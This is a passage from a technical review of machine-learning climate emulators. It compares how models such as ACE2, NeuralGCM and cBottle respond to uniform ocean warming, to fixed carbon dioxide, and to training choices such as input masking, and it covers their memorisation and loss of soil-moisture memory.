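The experiment warms only the ocean directly, but in physics-based models the land warms even more than the ocean. Air over a warmer ocean holds more water vapour, which releases more heat when it condenses in rising air, so the air several kilometres up warms more than the surface. In the tropics, air motions spread this warmth until the temperature at that height is nearly the same over land and ocean.

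The effect at the surface then depends on humidity. Rising air cools by almost 10 °C per kilometre until water starts to condense, and more slowly after that. A warmer climate reduces the cooling rate after condensation starts but doesn't change the rate before it. Air over land is drier, so condensation starts higher up and the change affects less of the air column.

Suppose condensation starts at 0.5 km over the ocean and at 2 km over land, and 2 °C of ocean warming reduces the cooling rate above those heights by 0.2 °C per kilometre. At 5 km, the air warms by 2 + 4.5 × 0.2 = 2.9 °C. The land surface below it warms by 2.9 − 3 × 0.2 = 2.3 °C.

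No observations can confirm the full response, because the real ocean has warmed unevenly and carbon dioxide has risen at the same time. Researchers therefore compare emulators with physics-based models. Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026) analysed seven such models in *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*. Air near the surface warmed by 1.05 °C on average for each degree of ocean warming, with a standard deviation of only 0.04 °C. Physics-based models also agree that global rainfall increases by roughly 3% per degree. They disagree much more about how clouds change the amount of sunlight the Earth reflects. An emulator that predicts cooling over land is therefore almost certainly wrong, but one whose clouds respond differently from those in a particular model may not be.

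### The AI Model Intercomparison Project

Nikolay Koldunov and Christian Lessig proposed AIMIP in late 2024, basing it on a project that has compared physics-based atmosphere models since 1989. Henn and colleagues describe the first phase, to which six groups submitted eight emulators.

Under the rules, developers could train only on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014. Each emulator then simulated the atmosphere from October 1978 to the end of 2024, using monthly maps of observed ocean temperature and sea ice, so the last ten years served as a test. Each group supplied five runs to show how much the results vary by chance. The protocol excluded carbon dioxide as an input, partly because a network can use its steady rise to identify the year. It also included runs with the ocean 2 and 4 °C warmer.

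An ocean temperature map has no values over land, but most networks need a number in every grid cell. The table shows how each group dealt with this and how the land responded to the warmer ocean. The reference was GFDL-CM4, a physics-based American climate model, run with the same kind of prescribed ocean.

| Emulator | Developers | Type | Ocean temperature map over land | Response of the land |
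|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE2.1-ERA5 | Allen Institute for AI | Network, 6-hour steps | Emulator's own land temperature | Cools |
| ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen | ArchesWeather team | Networks trained on daily averages | Constant average, not raised in the test | Warms, but without the extra warming expected over land |
| cBottle-1.3 | NVIDIA | Diffusion model, separate snapshots | 17 °C everywhere, not raised | Cools |
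| DLESyM | University of Washington and NVIDIA | Network, 6-hour steps | Interpolated from coast to coast, raised with the ocean | Close to CM4 |
| MD-1.5 | University of Maryland | Diffusion model, monthly steps | Constant average, not raised | Cools |
| NeuralGCM and NeuralGCM-HRD | Google Research | Hybrid | Learned land values | Close to CM4 |

NeuralGCM-HRD is NeuralGCM with an extra network that sharpens its output from a grid of about 280 km to one of about 100 km.

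### The historical climate

Most of the emulators reproduced average conditions in ERA5 more closely than CM4 did. According to Henn, the best ones had about half its error for quantities such as near-surface temperature. This comparison favours the emulators, because they were trained on ERA5 and CM4 was not tuned to it. The emulators also had larger errors in the test decade than in the training period, and most of them were too cold.

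Henn and colleagues measured the response to El Niño by calculating how much temperature, rainfall and other variables changed in each grid cell per degree of warming in a central part of the tropical Pacific. Most emulators came slightly closer to ERA5 than CM4 did. The emulators' training data included several El Niños, so this is good evidence that they respond correctly to a pattern of ocean warming that they were trained on.

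The long-term trends were less consistent. NeuralGCM, DLESyM and both versions of ArchesWeather captured most of the faster warming of 2015–2024, but ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle-1.3 and MD-1.5 underestimated it. ACE2.1-ERA5 and MD-1.5 also warmed too slowly during the training period. An earlier version of ACE2 followed the observed trend well, and Henn and colleagues think ACE2.1-ERA5 probably does worse because it lacks a carbon dioxide input.

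### The response to 2 and 4 °C

With a warmer ocean, the emulators disagreed far more than they had about the historical climate. NeuralGCM-HRD and DLESyM came fairly close to CM4, including the stronger warming over land. In ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle-1.3 and MD-1.5, the land cooled and the air over the ocean warmed too little. The same three had underestimated the warming of 2015–2024, so too weak a trend in a held-out decade may predict errors in a warmer climate. But with so few independent designs, the match could be a coincidence.

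ACE2.1-ERA5 never received carbon dioxide as an input, so it could not use the shortcut that earlier ACE2 emulators had learned. It still simulated cooling over land, so removing that input does not solve the problem.

ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen fell between these groups. Singh, Brunstein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Skill and Stability of ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen under Multi-Decadal Climate Simulations*, found that ArchesWeatherGen remained stable and warmed about twice as much in the 4 °C test as in the 2 °C test. Its air warmed less than the ocean in both tests, while the air in the two physics-based models used for comparison warmed about as much as the ocean.

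The rainfall results were more encouraging. Like CM4, most of the emulators that predict rainfall showed an increase in the tropical zones where winds converge.

### Three emulators compared with AM4

Zhang and Merlis (2025), in *The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models*, examined the response in more detail. They ran ACE2-ERA5, cBottle and NeuralGCM for ten years with a normal ocean and ten years with an ocean 2 °C warmer. They chose 2 °C to stay closer to the training data. They compared the results with those of AM4, the atmosphere model within CM4.

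| Response to a 2 °C warmer ocean | cBottle | ACE2-ERA5 | NeuralGCM | AM4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Warms too little | Warms in some regions, cools in others | Warms more than the ocean | Warms more than the ocean |
| Global average near the surface | Below 2 °C | Below 2 °C | Above 2 °C | Above 2 °C |
| Upper air in the tropics | Warms about as much as the surface | Warms about as much as the surface | Warms more than the surface | Warms more than the surface |
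| Extreme daily rain in the tropics, change per °C | +4.5% | +3.1% | +3.8% | +4.6% |
| Energy balance of the planet | Gains energy | Loses energy, but less than AM4 | Not available | Loses energy |

All three emulators increased global rainfall by roughly the expected 3% per degree. ACE2-ERA5 did so even though it got the land temperature wrong. Zhang and Merlis suggest that it learned two relationships from today's weather: warm air can hold more water vapour, and heavy rain falls where there is a lot of vapour. In the tropics, rain is usually light until the air column contains about 50 mm of water, and then increases steeply.

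Warmer air needs more vapour to become saturated, so the humidity threshold for heavy rain should rise with temperature. It rose by about 10 mm in NeuralGCM, which was closest to AM4, and by less in some of the others. A threshold that is too low produces too much rain, but the emulators' rainfall in the most humid columns also increased less than AM4's, which produces too little. These errors partly cancelled, so an emulator can get the global total right even if its relationship between humidity and rain is wrong.

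cBottle's most serious problem was its energy balance. A warmer planet should lose more energy to space than it gains, which limits further warming. In cBottle, the Earth reflected so much less sunlight after the ocean warmed that the extra sunlight it absorbed exceeded the extra heat it radiated. If the ocean temperature had been free to respond, it would have kept rising without limit. ACE2-ERA5 had a stable balance but lost much less energy than AM4, partly because its air had warmed less.

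Zhang and Merlis then warmed only patches of the ocean, and cBottle's energy balance became stable. The training data contain similar conditions, because El Niño also warms one part of the ocean, but nothing close to 2 °C of warming everywhere at once. cBottle can therefore respond well to large local changes but fail when similar changes cover the globe.

None of the three emulators matched AM4's change in the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. In cBottle and ACE2-ERA5, the average winds implied that air flowed through the Earth's surface at some latitudes. The high-altitude westerly winds strengthened in AM4 and NeuralGCM, as expected from how their upper air warmed. The wind changes in ACE2-ERA5 and cBottle had no clear relationship to the existing winds.

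NeuralGCM also became unstable in the first version of the warming experiment. Zhang and Merlis switched to average ocean temperatures for 2000–2020, which is closer to the model's training period, and the model then ran for the full ten years. It drifted and eventually failed on NVIDIA's graphics processors, so they used Google's own chips.

### NeuralGCM against several physics-based models

AIMIP and Zhang and Merlis use essentially the same reference, because AM4 is part of CM4. Chen and colleagues make a broader comparison, but only for NeuralGCM. They ran it over 1979–2014 three times with the ocean 2 °C warmer and three times with it 4 °C warmer. They also made sets of 20 one-year runs with the ocean 1, 2, 3 and 4 °C warmer.

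| Global change per °C of ocean warming | Near-surface temperature | Rainfall |
|---|---|---|
| Seven physics-based models, 4 °C | 1.05 °C | 3.44% |
| NeuralGCM, 36 years, 2 °C | 0.97 °C | 4.20% |
| NeuralGCM, 36 years, 4 °C | 0.75 °C | 4.08% |
| NeuralGCM, one year, 2 °C | 0.94 °C | 3.84% |
| NeuralGCM, one year, 4 °C | 0.89 °C | 3.68% |

Averaged over the two sets of long runs, NeuralGCM's near-surface air warmed by 0.86 °C per degree of ocean warming, which Chen and colleagues describe as closely matching the physics-based models. But the response weakened as the ocean got warmer, from 0.97 °C per degree in the set with less warming to 0.75 °C when the ocean warmed by 4 °C. At 4 °C, the air warmed by only 3.0 °C in NeuralGCM, compared with 4.2 °C in the physics-based models. Chen and colleagues expected some underestimate because NeuralGCM does not simulate changes in the land surface,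 but the weakening suggests that it also extrapolates less well the further it gets from its training data. NeuralGCM's developers had also reported in 2024 that it departed from physics-based models at 4 °C.

The AIMIP version did better with the ocean 4 °C warmer, at least in its broad pattern of warming. It was trained on data from 1979–2014, while Chen and colleagues used a version trained on data from 2001–2018, and the two also differ in other ways. Results for one version of an emulator may therefore not hold for another, even when both have the same solver.

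NeuralGCM made larger errors higher in the atmosphere. The pattern of its temperature change had a correlation of 0.62 with that of the physics-based models up to about 16 km, but only 0.39 when the comparison included the air above. It cooled the tropical stratosphere too much. In the real world, rising carbon dioxide and the loss of ozone have cooled the stratosphere while the ocean has warmed. Chen and colleagues think that NeuralGCM, which receives neither gas as an input, learned to cool the stratosphere whenever the ocean warms.

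NeuralGCM also simulated the wrong shifts in the westerly jets, the belts of strong wind at middle latitudes. In the physics-based models, the jets shifted towards the poles by 0.38° of latitude per degree of warming in both hemispheres. In NeuralGCM, the northern jet had no statistically significant shift, and the southern jet moved 0.64° towards the equator. This error could matter for regional projections because storms and rain tend to follow the jets.

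### Is the test fair?

Henn and colleagues designed the warming runs to test generalisation and wrote in the protocol that "large biases or instability are to be expected" from emulators trained only on ERA5. They add that a poor result may not indicate how useful an emulator is in a climate close to today's. This is a reasonable defence of using cBottle to study the weather of 1995, but it does not help someone who wants a projection for 2080. Henn and colleagues call the disagreement "problematic for modeling of climate change".

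The test is also artificial. Henn calls it a shock, because the whole ocean warms at once, and says it is physically unlikely. A real ocean would warm slowly and unevenly, while sea ice retreated and greenhouse gases rose. An emulator that fails this test could still do better under realistic warming, because the inputs would change together as they did during training. But it might then be relying on that pattern rather than on having learned the effect of each input.

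A more technical objection concerns the missing values over land. In cBottle-1.3, ArchesWeather and MD-1.5, the filled values stay fixed when the ocean warms. The network then receives a map with an unfamiliar jump of up to 4 °C at every coast, and may respond as if the land were still cool. In DLESyM the filled values rise too, so it receives a different perturbation. The filled values can't fully explain the results, because ArchesWeather also keeps them fixed but warms the land, while ACE2.1-ERA5 needs no filled values but cools it. Henn and colleagues conclude that other factors, such as the network's design, must play a part.

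One of the paper's two anonymous referees raised these points in *Reviewer Comments on "AIMIP Phase 1"* (August 2026) and asked for major revisions. The referee wanted the paper to document the change each emulator actually received, and to distinguish numerical instability from stable but unrealistic behaviour. The emulators differ in design, training method, time step and purpose, so the project compares complete systems and cannot show which design choice caused a result.

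The same referee objected to using CM4 as a benchmark. AIMIP had only one historical run of it, which ended in 2014, so it was not available for the test decade. The referee recommended treating CM4 as context rather than as representative of physics-based models. This weakens detailed comparisons with CM4, but not the finding that three emulators wrongly cool the land, because that cooling conflicts with physics-based models in general.

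The second referee, who in October considered the paper ready to publish, described ocean temperature as a "back-door" through which the emulators can learn about human influence, even without carbon dioxide as an input. On this view, emulators with little warming trend had probably used ocean temperature less during training. That would fit the weak response of ACE2.1-ERA5 and MD-1.5 to a warmer ocean, but would not explain why the land cooled.

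AIMIP also had no linear emulator. A straight-line fit between past ocean and land temperatures would at least have predicted warming over land, because both have risen together. But it would have counted warming that greenhouse gases caused directly as part of the land's response to the ocean. In the physics-based models that Baxter and colleagues examined, the ocean alone produced about two thirds of the historical land warming. A linear emulator fitted to the full warming would therefore exaggerate the land's response to the ocean by about half, which is a large error but smaller than getting the sign wrong.

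### What the two successes suggest

NeuralGCM's success supports the case for building known physics into an emulator. Its solver can carry warmth from the ocean to the land even in a climate outside the training data. Zhang and Merlis think the solver also explains why NeuralGCM's winds and temperatures change consistently with each other. The weaknesses that they and Chen and colleagues found, including those in the stratosphere and in tropical convection, depend at least partly on what the network has learned.

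Dubey, Abbot and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models*, warmed the ocean by 4 °C in three models and searched for the pattern of ocean cooling that would best return land temperatures to normal. The models were NeuralGCM, JAX-GCM, which has the same type of solver as NeuralGCM but uses conventional formulas instead of a network, and LUCIE, a fully learned emulator trained on ERA5. In NeuralGCM and JAX-GCM, the best pattern cooled the ocean most at 45° north. In LUCIE, it cooled the ocean most at 20° north and south, and least at 45° north.

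The two models with similar solvers therefore agreed on which parts of the ocean matter most for land temperature, even though one uses learned physics and the other doesn't. This agreement would be expected if the solver controls the response. But the results for NeuralGCM and LUCIE came from single runs, and the pattern found in JAX-GCM also worked well in LUCIE, so the difference should not be overstated.

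DLESyM is fully learned and also came close to CM4, but this may not show that a solver is unnecessary, because the experiment raised DLESyM's filled-in temperatures over land along with those of the ocean. A mask helps the network learn to ignore those values, but the network can still use them. DLESyM may therefore have warmed the land partly because its input there was 4 °C warmer, and not only because the simulated air carried heat from the ocean. Baxter and colleagues also found that it underestimates the ratio of land to ocean warming in the historical record, which is another reason for doubt. Repeating the test with the filled-in values held fixed would help to show whether they caused some of the warming over land.

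There is stronger evidence that a fully learned emulator can pass these tests. In *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) trained a new version of ACE on simulations from the physics-based model SHiELD. In some of these simulations, the whole ocean warmed by 1 °C a year for five years while carbon dioxide varied independently. With the ocean 4 °C warmer, the typical error in the emulator's near-surface temperature response was only 0.22 °C. An older version, trained only on SHiELD's simulations of the historical period, had cooled the land.

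The new version had no solver and used less training data in total, about 90 simulated years instead of 132. A third version, with the new design but trained without the special runs, did better than the old one but much worse than the new one, so most of the improvement came from the choice of training data. But the special runs included uniform ocean warming of up to 5 °C, so the emulator was interpolating at 4 °C, while NeuralGCM had to extrapolate from the historical record.

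## Tests of whether emulators respond to the right causes

An emulator can match the historical record without having learned the effect of each input. This is why tests with a uniformly warmer ocean revealed errors that had not appeared in simulations of the past. To check what an emulator has learned, researchers hold one input fixed or look for changes that none of the inputs should cause.

### How an emulator can be right for the wrong reason

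A steadily rising input can identify the year. Carbon dioxide, for example, averaged about 363 parts per million in 1997 and has been higher in every later year. A network can therefore learn that later years are warmer, or that a major El Niño occurred at a certain carbon dioxide level, without learning how the gas affects the atmosphere. Henn and colleagues excluded carbon dioxide from AIMIP because of earlier problems of this kind.

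An emulator can also attribute one driver's effect to another. If its inputs include both carbon dioxide and ocean temperature, which rise together, it may use carbon dioxide to predict warming that the ocean caused. If it receives only ocean temperature, it may attribute to the ocean changes that carbon dioxide caused, an error called omitted-variable bias. Suppose the ocean warms by 0.5 °C while carbon dioxide and ozone loss cool the stratosphere by 1 °C. An emulator given only ocean temperature can match this by learning that the stratosphere cools by 2 °C for each degree of ocean warming. It would then predict 8 °C of cooling for an ocean 4 °C warmer, although the ocean caused none of the original cooling.

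Finally, a large network can memorise what happened in particular months of its training data. It will then simulate those months very well but fail on later ones.

### Regional trends that looked right

*Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI Emulator, ACE2* (Rucker, Baxter and colleagues, 2025) compares 1981–2014 trends in ACE2-ERA5 and NeuralGCM with those in ERA5 and physics-based models. It uses 37 runs of each emulator, all given observed ocean temperature and sea ice. It counts a model as capturing a trend if ERA5's value falls within the middle 90% of that model's runs.

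ACE2-ERA5 did very well on average temperature. Physics-based models warm the upper air in the tropics too much, but ACE2-ERA5 and NeuralGCM came close to ERA5. In the northern middle latitudes, ACE2-ERA5 matched the warming at different heights better than NeuralGCM, even though ACE2-ERA5 has no solver for air motion. Both emulators also captured the especially fast warming of the Arctic, but this was an easier test because their inputs included the observed retreat of sea ice.

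The results for heat extremes and drying were mixed:

| Observed trend | ACE2-ERA5 | NeuralGCM | Physics-based models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hottest day of the year, Western Europe | Captured | Captured | Captured |
| Hottest day of the year, US Midwest | Missed | Captured | Missed |
| Hottest day of the year, US Southwest | Missed | Missed | Captured |
| Drying of the air, US Southwest | Missed | Missed | Missed |
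| Drying of the air, southern South America | Captured | Missed | Missed |

Rucker and colleagues suggested that ACE2-ERA5 sometimes did better than NeuralGCM because it also had carbon dioxide as an input. They found similar results in training and test years, but ACE2-ERA5's test decade lies between training years, so the comparison could not show whether the model was using carbon dioxide correctly.

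### Holding carbon dioxide fixed

Baxter and colleagues ran ACE2-ERA5 another 37 times with the same observed ocean but with carbon dioxide fixed at its average for the training years. The warming over land disappeared, and so did nearly all the warming of the upper air in the tropics. In the comparable test described earlier, physics-based models kept about two thirds of their land warming (0.60 of 0.90 °C). ACE2-ERA5 had therefore matched these trends mainly through its carbon dioxide input.

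The two experiments differ because the physics-based models also held aerosols and ozone fixed. Clark and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with ACE2-SHiELD, an emulator of the physics-based model SHiELD. They ran both with carbon dioxide fixed at its 1979 level and the ocean warming as observed. SHiELD warmed almost as much as usual, but global temperature in ACE2-SHiELD rose by only about 0.3 °C between 1980 and 2020. The emulator correctly kept the stratosphere near its 1979 temperature. It had learned the cooling effect of carbon dioxide on the stratosphere, but gave carbon dioxide too much influence near the surface.

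An emulator that gets the causes of one trend badly wrong can still divide another between its causes much as physics-based models do. Since 1981, summer winds over the North Atlantic and Europe have changed in a wave-like pattern, with stronger northward winds in some places and stronger southward winds in others. With carbon dioxide fixed, ACE2-ERA5 kept 31% of this trend by a measure that depends on the wave's position and strength, and 68% by one that depends only on its strength. Physics-based models kept 31% and 69%.

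### What removing an input proves

If a trend disappears when carbon dioxide is held fixed, the trained network needed changing carbon dioxide to produce it. This is stronger evidence than an importance score because the experiment changes the input and reruns the whole simulation. As with importance scores, judging whether the dependence is a fault still requires outside knowledge of the physics.

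The result can also depend on the value at which the input is held. Suppose an emulator calculates warming as T × C, where T is ocean temperature and C is carbon dioxide, and both rise from 0 to 1. Warming then also rises from 0 to 1. Holding C at 0 removes all the warming, while holding it at 1 removes none. Holding T at 0 also removes all of it, so each input can seem responsible for the whole trend. A single run with one input held fixed therefore doesn't uniquely divide the warming between causes.

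A recent ocean combined with an old carbon dioxide level is also an unfamiliar input, so the network may respond badly to it even if it would respond sensibly to smaller changes. A bad response is still a failure for someone who wants to study the two causes separately, but it may not show how the network works under familiar conditions.

An emulator that passes a mild test can still fail a harder one. Clark and colleagues trained a version of their newer emulator only on historical simulations and settled climates. It predicted surface warming reasonably accurately with carbon dioxide fixed at the 1979 level, but made large errors when the ocean was 4 °C warmer.

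Developers can also leave an input out and train a new network. This shows whether the remaining inputs are sufficient, but it doesn't show how the original network used the missing one. ACE2.1-ERA5, trained without carbon dioxide, simulated very little warming over land. In a linear regression, dropping one of two perfectly correlated inputs transfers its whole effect to the other, but that did not happen here. Comparing it with ACE2-ERA5 doesn't isolate the effect of removing carbon dioxide, because the developers also started the training data in 1979 instead of 1940 and changed parts of the network.

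### Warming, cooling and winds without carbon dioxide

None of the AIMIP emulators received carbon dioxide as an input, and their land warming varied widely. Baxter and colleagues report a range of −0.28 to 1.18 °C over 34 years, compared with 0.63 to 1.06 °C for physics-based models and 0.96 °C in ERA5. Each range excludes the highest and lowest 5% of runs. MD-1.5 cooled slightly, and without it the emulators' range is 0.26 to 1.24 °C. Some of the remaining spread comes from ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen, whose land temperature jumped at a random time between 1981 and 1994.

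Both versions of NeuralGCM followed ERA5 closely, but perhaps partly for the wrong reason. An emulator given only ocean and sea ice conditions should perhaps warm by only 0.60 °C, the amount the ocean alone produced in physics-based models. If it matches the full 0.96 °C, its response to the ocean may include warming that greenhouse gases caused directly. This explanation is uncertain, because NeuralGCM did not warm too much when researchers raised the ocean temperature uniformly.

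The stratosphere provides clearer evidence. Most of the AIMIP emulators simulated stratospheric cooling, although they received neither carbon dioxide nor ozone as an input. They probably learned to associate a warmer ocean with a colder stratosphere, as Chen and colleagues suspected of NeuralGCM. ACE2.1-ERA5 had almost no stratospheric trend, which disagrees with ERA5 but is closer to what the emulator's inputs should cause. This may be accidental, because it also showed little warming lower in the atmosphere.

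ACE2.1-ERA5 and ArchesWeatherGen also produced a realistic wind trend without the temperature change that normally accompanies it. The southern summer jet has moved towards the pole, and theory links this shift to a growing temperature contrast at high altitude between the subtropics and the polar region. Both emulators reproduced the shift without the growing contrast, and evaluating wind alone would not have revealed the mismatch.

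The best evidence of memorisation comes from the quasi-biennial oscillation, in which the winds high above the equator switch from blowing from the east to blowing from the west and back again in a little over two years. Waves rising from the lower atmosphere drive these reversals, so ocean temperature does not set their timing. Five independent simulations should therefore drift out of step with one another and with the real winds.

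In all five runs of cBottle-1.3, however, the winds had a correlation of 0.98 with ERA5 from 1980 to 2014, but −0.1 from 2015 to 2024, after the training data ended. cBottle generates its weather from the month's ocean temperature and the date, without a previous state of the stratosphere from which to continue the oscillation. Baxter and colleagues conclude that it had learned which stratospheric winds went with each ocean temperature pattern in the training data. A detailed map of the ocean can thus identify a particular month, so withholding carbon dioxide doesn't remove all the information about time from a model's inputs.

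cBottle did not memorise everything in the same way. After removing the trend, they found a correlation of 0.78 between its yearly land temperatures and ERA5's in the training period, and 0.87 in the test decade. Ocean temperature strongly affects land temperature from year to year, so cBottle could learn a relationship that still worked later. But it underestimated the continuing warming and was 0.85 °C too cold over land in the test decade, compared with 0.04 °C in the training period.

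Emulators also do not simply repeat their training data. Every emulator run had a weaker wave-like trend in European summer winds than ERA5, by the measure that includes the wave's position. The emulators also did not reproduce the drying of the lower tropical atmosphere that ERA5 shows before about 1993. They may be more accurate than ERA5 here, because other reanalyses disagree with it and the drying may be an artefact of the observations.

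### Training data that separate the causes

Clark and colleagues separated the two causes with the special SHiELD simulations mentioned earlier, in which the ocean warmed steadily while carbon dioxide varied independently. There were nine of these simulations, each five years long, and carbon dioxide changed every 30 days according to

X = 2ⁿ X₀.

Each time, they drew n at random from between −2 and 2, so the concentration could range from a quarter of X₀ to four times X₀. The central value X₀ was the 1997 level in three runs, twice that level in three, and four times that level in three. Across all nine runs, the concentration could therefore range from about 91 to about 5,800 parts per million. Each doubling of carbon dioxide adds roughly the same amount of heating, so drawing the exponent n at random samples the heating evenly. Thirty days gave the stratosphere time to adjust to each new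 level.

The emulator, ACE2S-SHiELD+, was trained on 30 years of simulations with random carbon dioxide levels, 30 years of historical simulations, and 30 years of settled climates with one, two and four times the 1997 carbon dioxide level. A comparison emulator with the same design was trained on 45 years of historical simulations and 45 years of settled climates, which is the same amount of data but without the random carbon dioxide levels.

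| Test | Earlier ACE2 emulators | New design without random carbon dioxide | New design with random carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide fixed at 1979 level | Surface warms far too little | Good near the surface, stratosphere too cold | Accurate |
| Ocean 4 °C warmer | Land cools | Better, but still large errors | Accurate |
| Carbon dioxide abruptly quadrupled | Atmosphere adjusts far too fast | Slower, but still too fast | Accurate |

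In the last test, the atmosphere in ACE2-SOM, the emulator joined to a simple ocean model, warmed far ahead of the ocean. SHiELD's stratosphere cooled by about 7.5 °C over 60 days, but ACE2-SOM's reached its new temperature in less than 15 days. Global rainfall in ACE2-SOM also fell by almost 1 mm a day, roughly ten times too much, because the emulator added water vapour to the air too quickly and so its built-in corrector reduced rainfall to balance the water budget.

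ACE2S-SHiELD+ reproduced the timing at every level of the atmosphere. It also reproduced the pattern of evaporation changes in the first week, with a decrease over most of the ocean and a slight increase over land. In ACE2-SOM and the version without random carbon dioxide, evaporation instead increased over most of the ocean. Clouds are a particularly demanding check because the emulator doesn't predict them directly. In SHiELD, cloud cover over the ocean shrinks soon after carbon dioxide rises, so less sunlight is reflected. ACE2S-SHiELD+ captured this too.

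A constraint that conserves global energy improved the version trained without random carbon dioxide, but its timing was still wrong. When the training data included the runs with random carbon dioxide, the emulator approximately conserved energy even without the constraint. Clark and colleagues trained each version from two random starting points and drew only conclusions that held for both.

This is good evidence that a deep network can learn to distinguish causes when its training data separate them. But the remedy covers only carbon dioxide and ocean temperature, whereas real scenarios also involve methane, aerosols and other influences. ACE2S-SHiELD+ uses a fixed seasonal cycle of sea ice in its simulations with the simple ocean, which reduces its sensitivity to carbon dioxide. One of its four 1,000-year simulations warmed abruptly by 1.6 °C after a disturbance in the stratosphere, and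 the cause is unknown. Most importantly, the remedy requires a physics-based model to generate the data, so developers who train only on ERA5 need a different approach.

### Hiding inputs during training

Yermakov, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE*, tried to improve their emulator's warming trend using ERA5 alone, without carbon dioxide. The emulator predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead, and the present atmosphere is usually enough to do this well. A network may therefore learn to rely on a few inputs and underuse the slow warming of the ocean.

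Their remedy, called masking, hides some of the inputs during training:

1. Choose a number from 0 to 20 at random, and hide that many of the 44 inputs.
2. Replace each hidden input with its average value, and tell the network which inputs are hidden.
3. Train the network to predict every output, including the next values of the hidden variables.

The network has to learn to predict each variable from different combinations of the others. After training, it receives all the inputs as usual.

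Global mean removal, used together with masking, subtracts the globe's average surface temperature from every temperature map. If the global average is 15 °C, a place at 20 °C appears as +5 °C. If the world and that place both warm by 2 °C, the value is still +5 °C, so the network receives a number like those in its training data. The network receives the average as a separate input, and the software adds it back to the predictions. Relative humidity is used in a similar way, to make a warmer climate look more like the training data.

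The next table shows the errors for 2015–2024, after the training and validation data ended. Negative trend errors mean too little warming. The last column gives the error in the total water vapour and cloud water above each square metre.

| Version | Temperature RMSE (°C) | Temperature trend error (°C per decade) | Water RMSE (kg/m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.47 |
| Masking only | 0.51 | −0.24 | 0.79 |
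| Global mean removal only | 0.40 | −0.28 | 0.54 |
| Both changes | 0.27 | −0.18 | 0.73 |

With global mean removal, masking reduced the trend error from −0.28 to −0.18 °C per decade and the temperature RMSE from 0.40 to 0.27 °C. It also improved the long-term averages of 47 of the 51 output variables. But without global mean removal, masking raised the temperature RMSE from 0.30 to 0.51 °C and improved the long-term averages of only 18 variables. In both cases, masking increased the error in atmospheric water because the air became too dry during the test decade.

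The size of the improvement depends on the baseline. Compared with the version that had neither change, the final emulator's temperature RMSE fell only from 0.30 to 0.27 °C, although its trend improved more. Each row in the table comes from a single training run. Yermakov and colleagues also trained five copies of each version on a coarser grid, where the two changes together reduced RMSE much more, from 0.51 to 0.17 °C. On that grid, adding masking to global mean removal changed the average trend error only from −0.23 to −0.20 °C per decade, a difference smaller than the typical variation between copies.

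A better trend also doesn't prove that the network has learned how the ocean warms the land, because some of the extra land warming may come directly from global mean removal. This method adds the average surface temperature back everywhere, and that average includes the prescribed ocean temperature. Simulating a uniformly warmer ocean would be a stricter test, especially if researchers also checked whether the stratosphere responded sensibly.

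### Inherited extremes and missing soil moisture

Some causes are missing from an emulator, so experiments on its inputs can't test how it responds to them. ACE2 and NeuralGCM, for example, don't track soil moisture, which has an important effect on air temperature. Wet soil keeps evaporating for weeks after rain and cools the air, while dry soil lets the air heat up faster.

*AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory* (Zhang, 2026) compares three ACE2 emulators with their "parents", the physics-based model or reanalysis that supplied their training data. This separates errors an emulator inherited from errors it introduced. Zhang also used runs of CAM6, a separate physics-based model, with the same ocean temperatures as the emulators to test whether those temperatures could explain any difference.

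Most of the emulators' errors in temperature extremes came from their training data. In SHiELD, the threshold for the hottest 1% of summer temperature departures from normal was 13% higher than in ERA5. The threshold was also too high in ACE2-SHiELD, by 9%, and in ACE2S-SHiELD+, by 10%. In ACE2-ERA5, it was within 4% of the ERA5 value. SHiELD also had 1.2 to 3.2 times as many hot days over land as ERA5 in 2001–2010, depending on the temperature used to define a hot day. ACE2-SHiELD reproduced this excess even though that decade was not in its training data.

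The loss of land memory was a new error. Zhang measured how strongly a day's temperature anomaly correlated with temperatures at the same place on later days. In summer, this correlation fell below 0.1 within 8 days in the ACE2 emulators, compared with 12 days in SHiELD and 11 in ERA5. Large-scale weather patterns lasted about as long in the emulators as in SHiELD and ERA5, so short-lived weather patterns don't explain the loss. CAM6 showed no significant loss in summer, so the choice of ocean temperatures doesn't explain it either.

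NeuralGCM appeared to reproduce the persistence of summer temperatures. Its ratio of persistence over land to persistence over the ocean was about 97% of ERA5's, compared with 54% for ACE2-ERA5. But its summer evaporation was too weakly correlated with earlier rainfall, as in the ACE2 emulators. In ERA5, summer evaporation has a correlation of 0.043 with rainfall two to four weeks earlier. NeuralGCM's correlation was only 19% of that, and the ACE2 emulators' correlations were 17% to 23% of those in the data they emulate. NeuralGCM can therefore have realistic temperature persistence without most of the link between rainfall and later evaporation that partly causes it in the real world.

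A correlation of 0.043 is small, but other evidence supports the explanation. In SHiELD and ERA5, accounting for soil moisture removed 92% to 93% of the summer correlation between evaporation and earlier rain. Accounting for land surface temperature, which ACE2 does simulate, removed none of it. ERA5's evaporation and soil moisture also come from a land model, so this is partly a comparison between models. NeuralGCM's advantage in temperature memory is less certain, because it was not significant over northern land alone and disappeared in winter.

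Leaving out soil moisture matters most for droughts and heat waves. In a real drought, dry soil makes later heat more intense, but an emulator without soil moisture cannot carry the effect of low rainfall forward for weeks. Large sets of simulations from such an emulator could underestimate how often drought and extreme heat occur together, even if its temperature statistics look right. Rucker and colleagues also suspected that missing land processes contributed to the emulators' errors in heat extremes and drying over the US Southwest. Testing that suspicion would require comparing two emulators that differ only in whether they simulate soil moisture.

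## Small perturbations, retraining and long runs

Warming the whole ocean is a large change to an emulator's inputs. Robustness also depends on how the emulator responds to changes that should hardly affect the climate it simulates, such as a tiny error in the starting weather, a new training run or another decade of simulation.

### Why some small changes should grow

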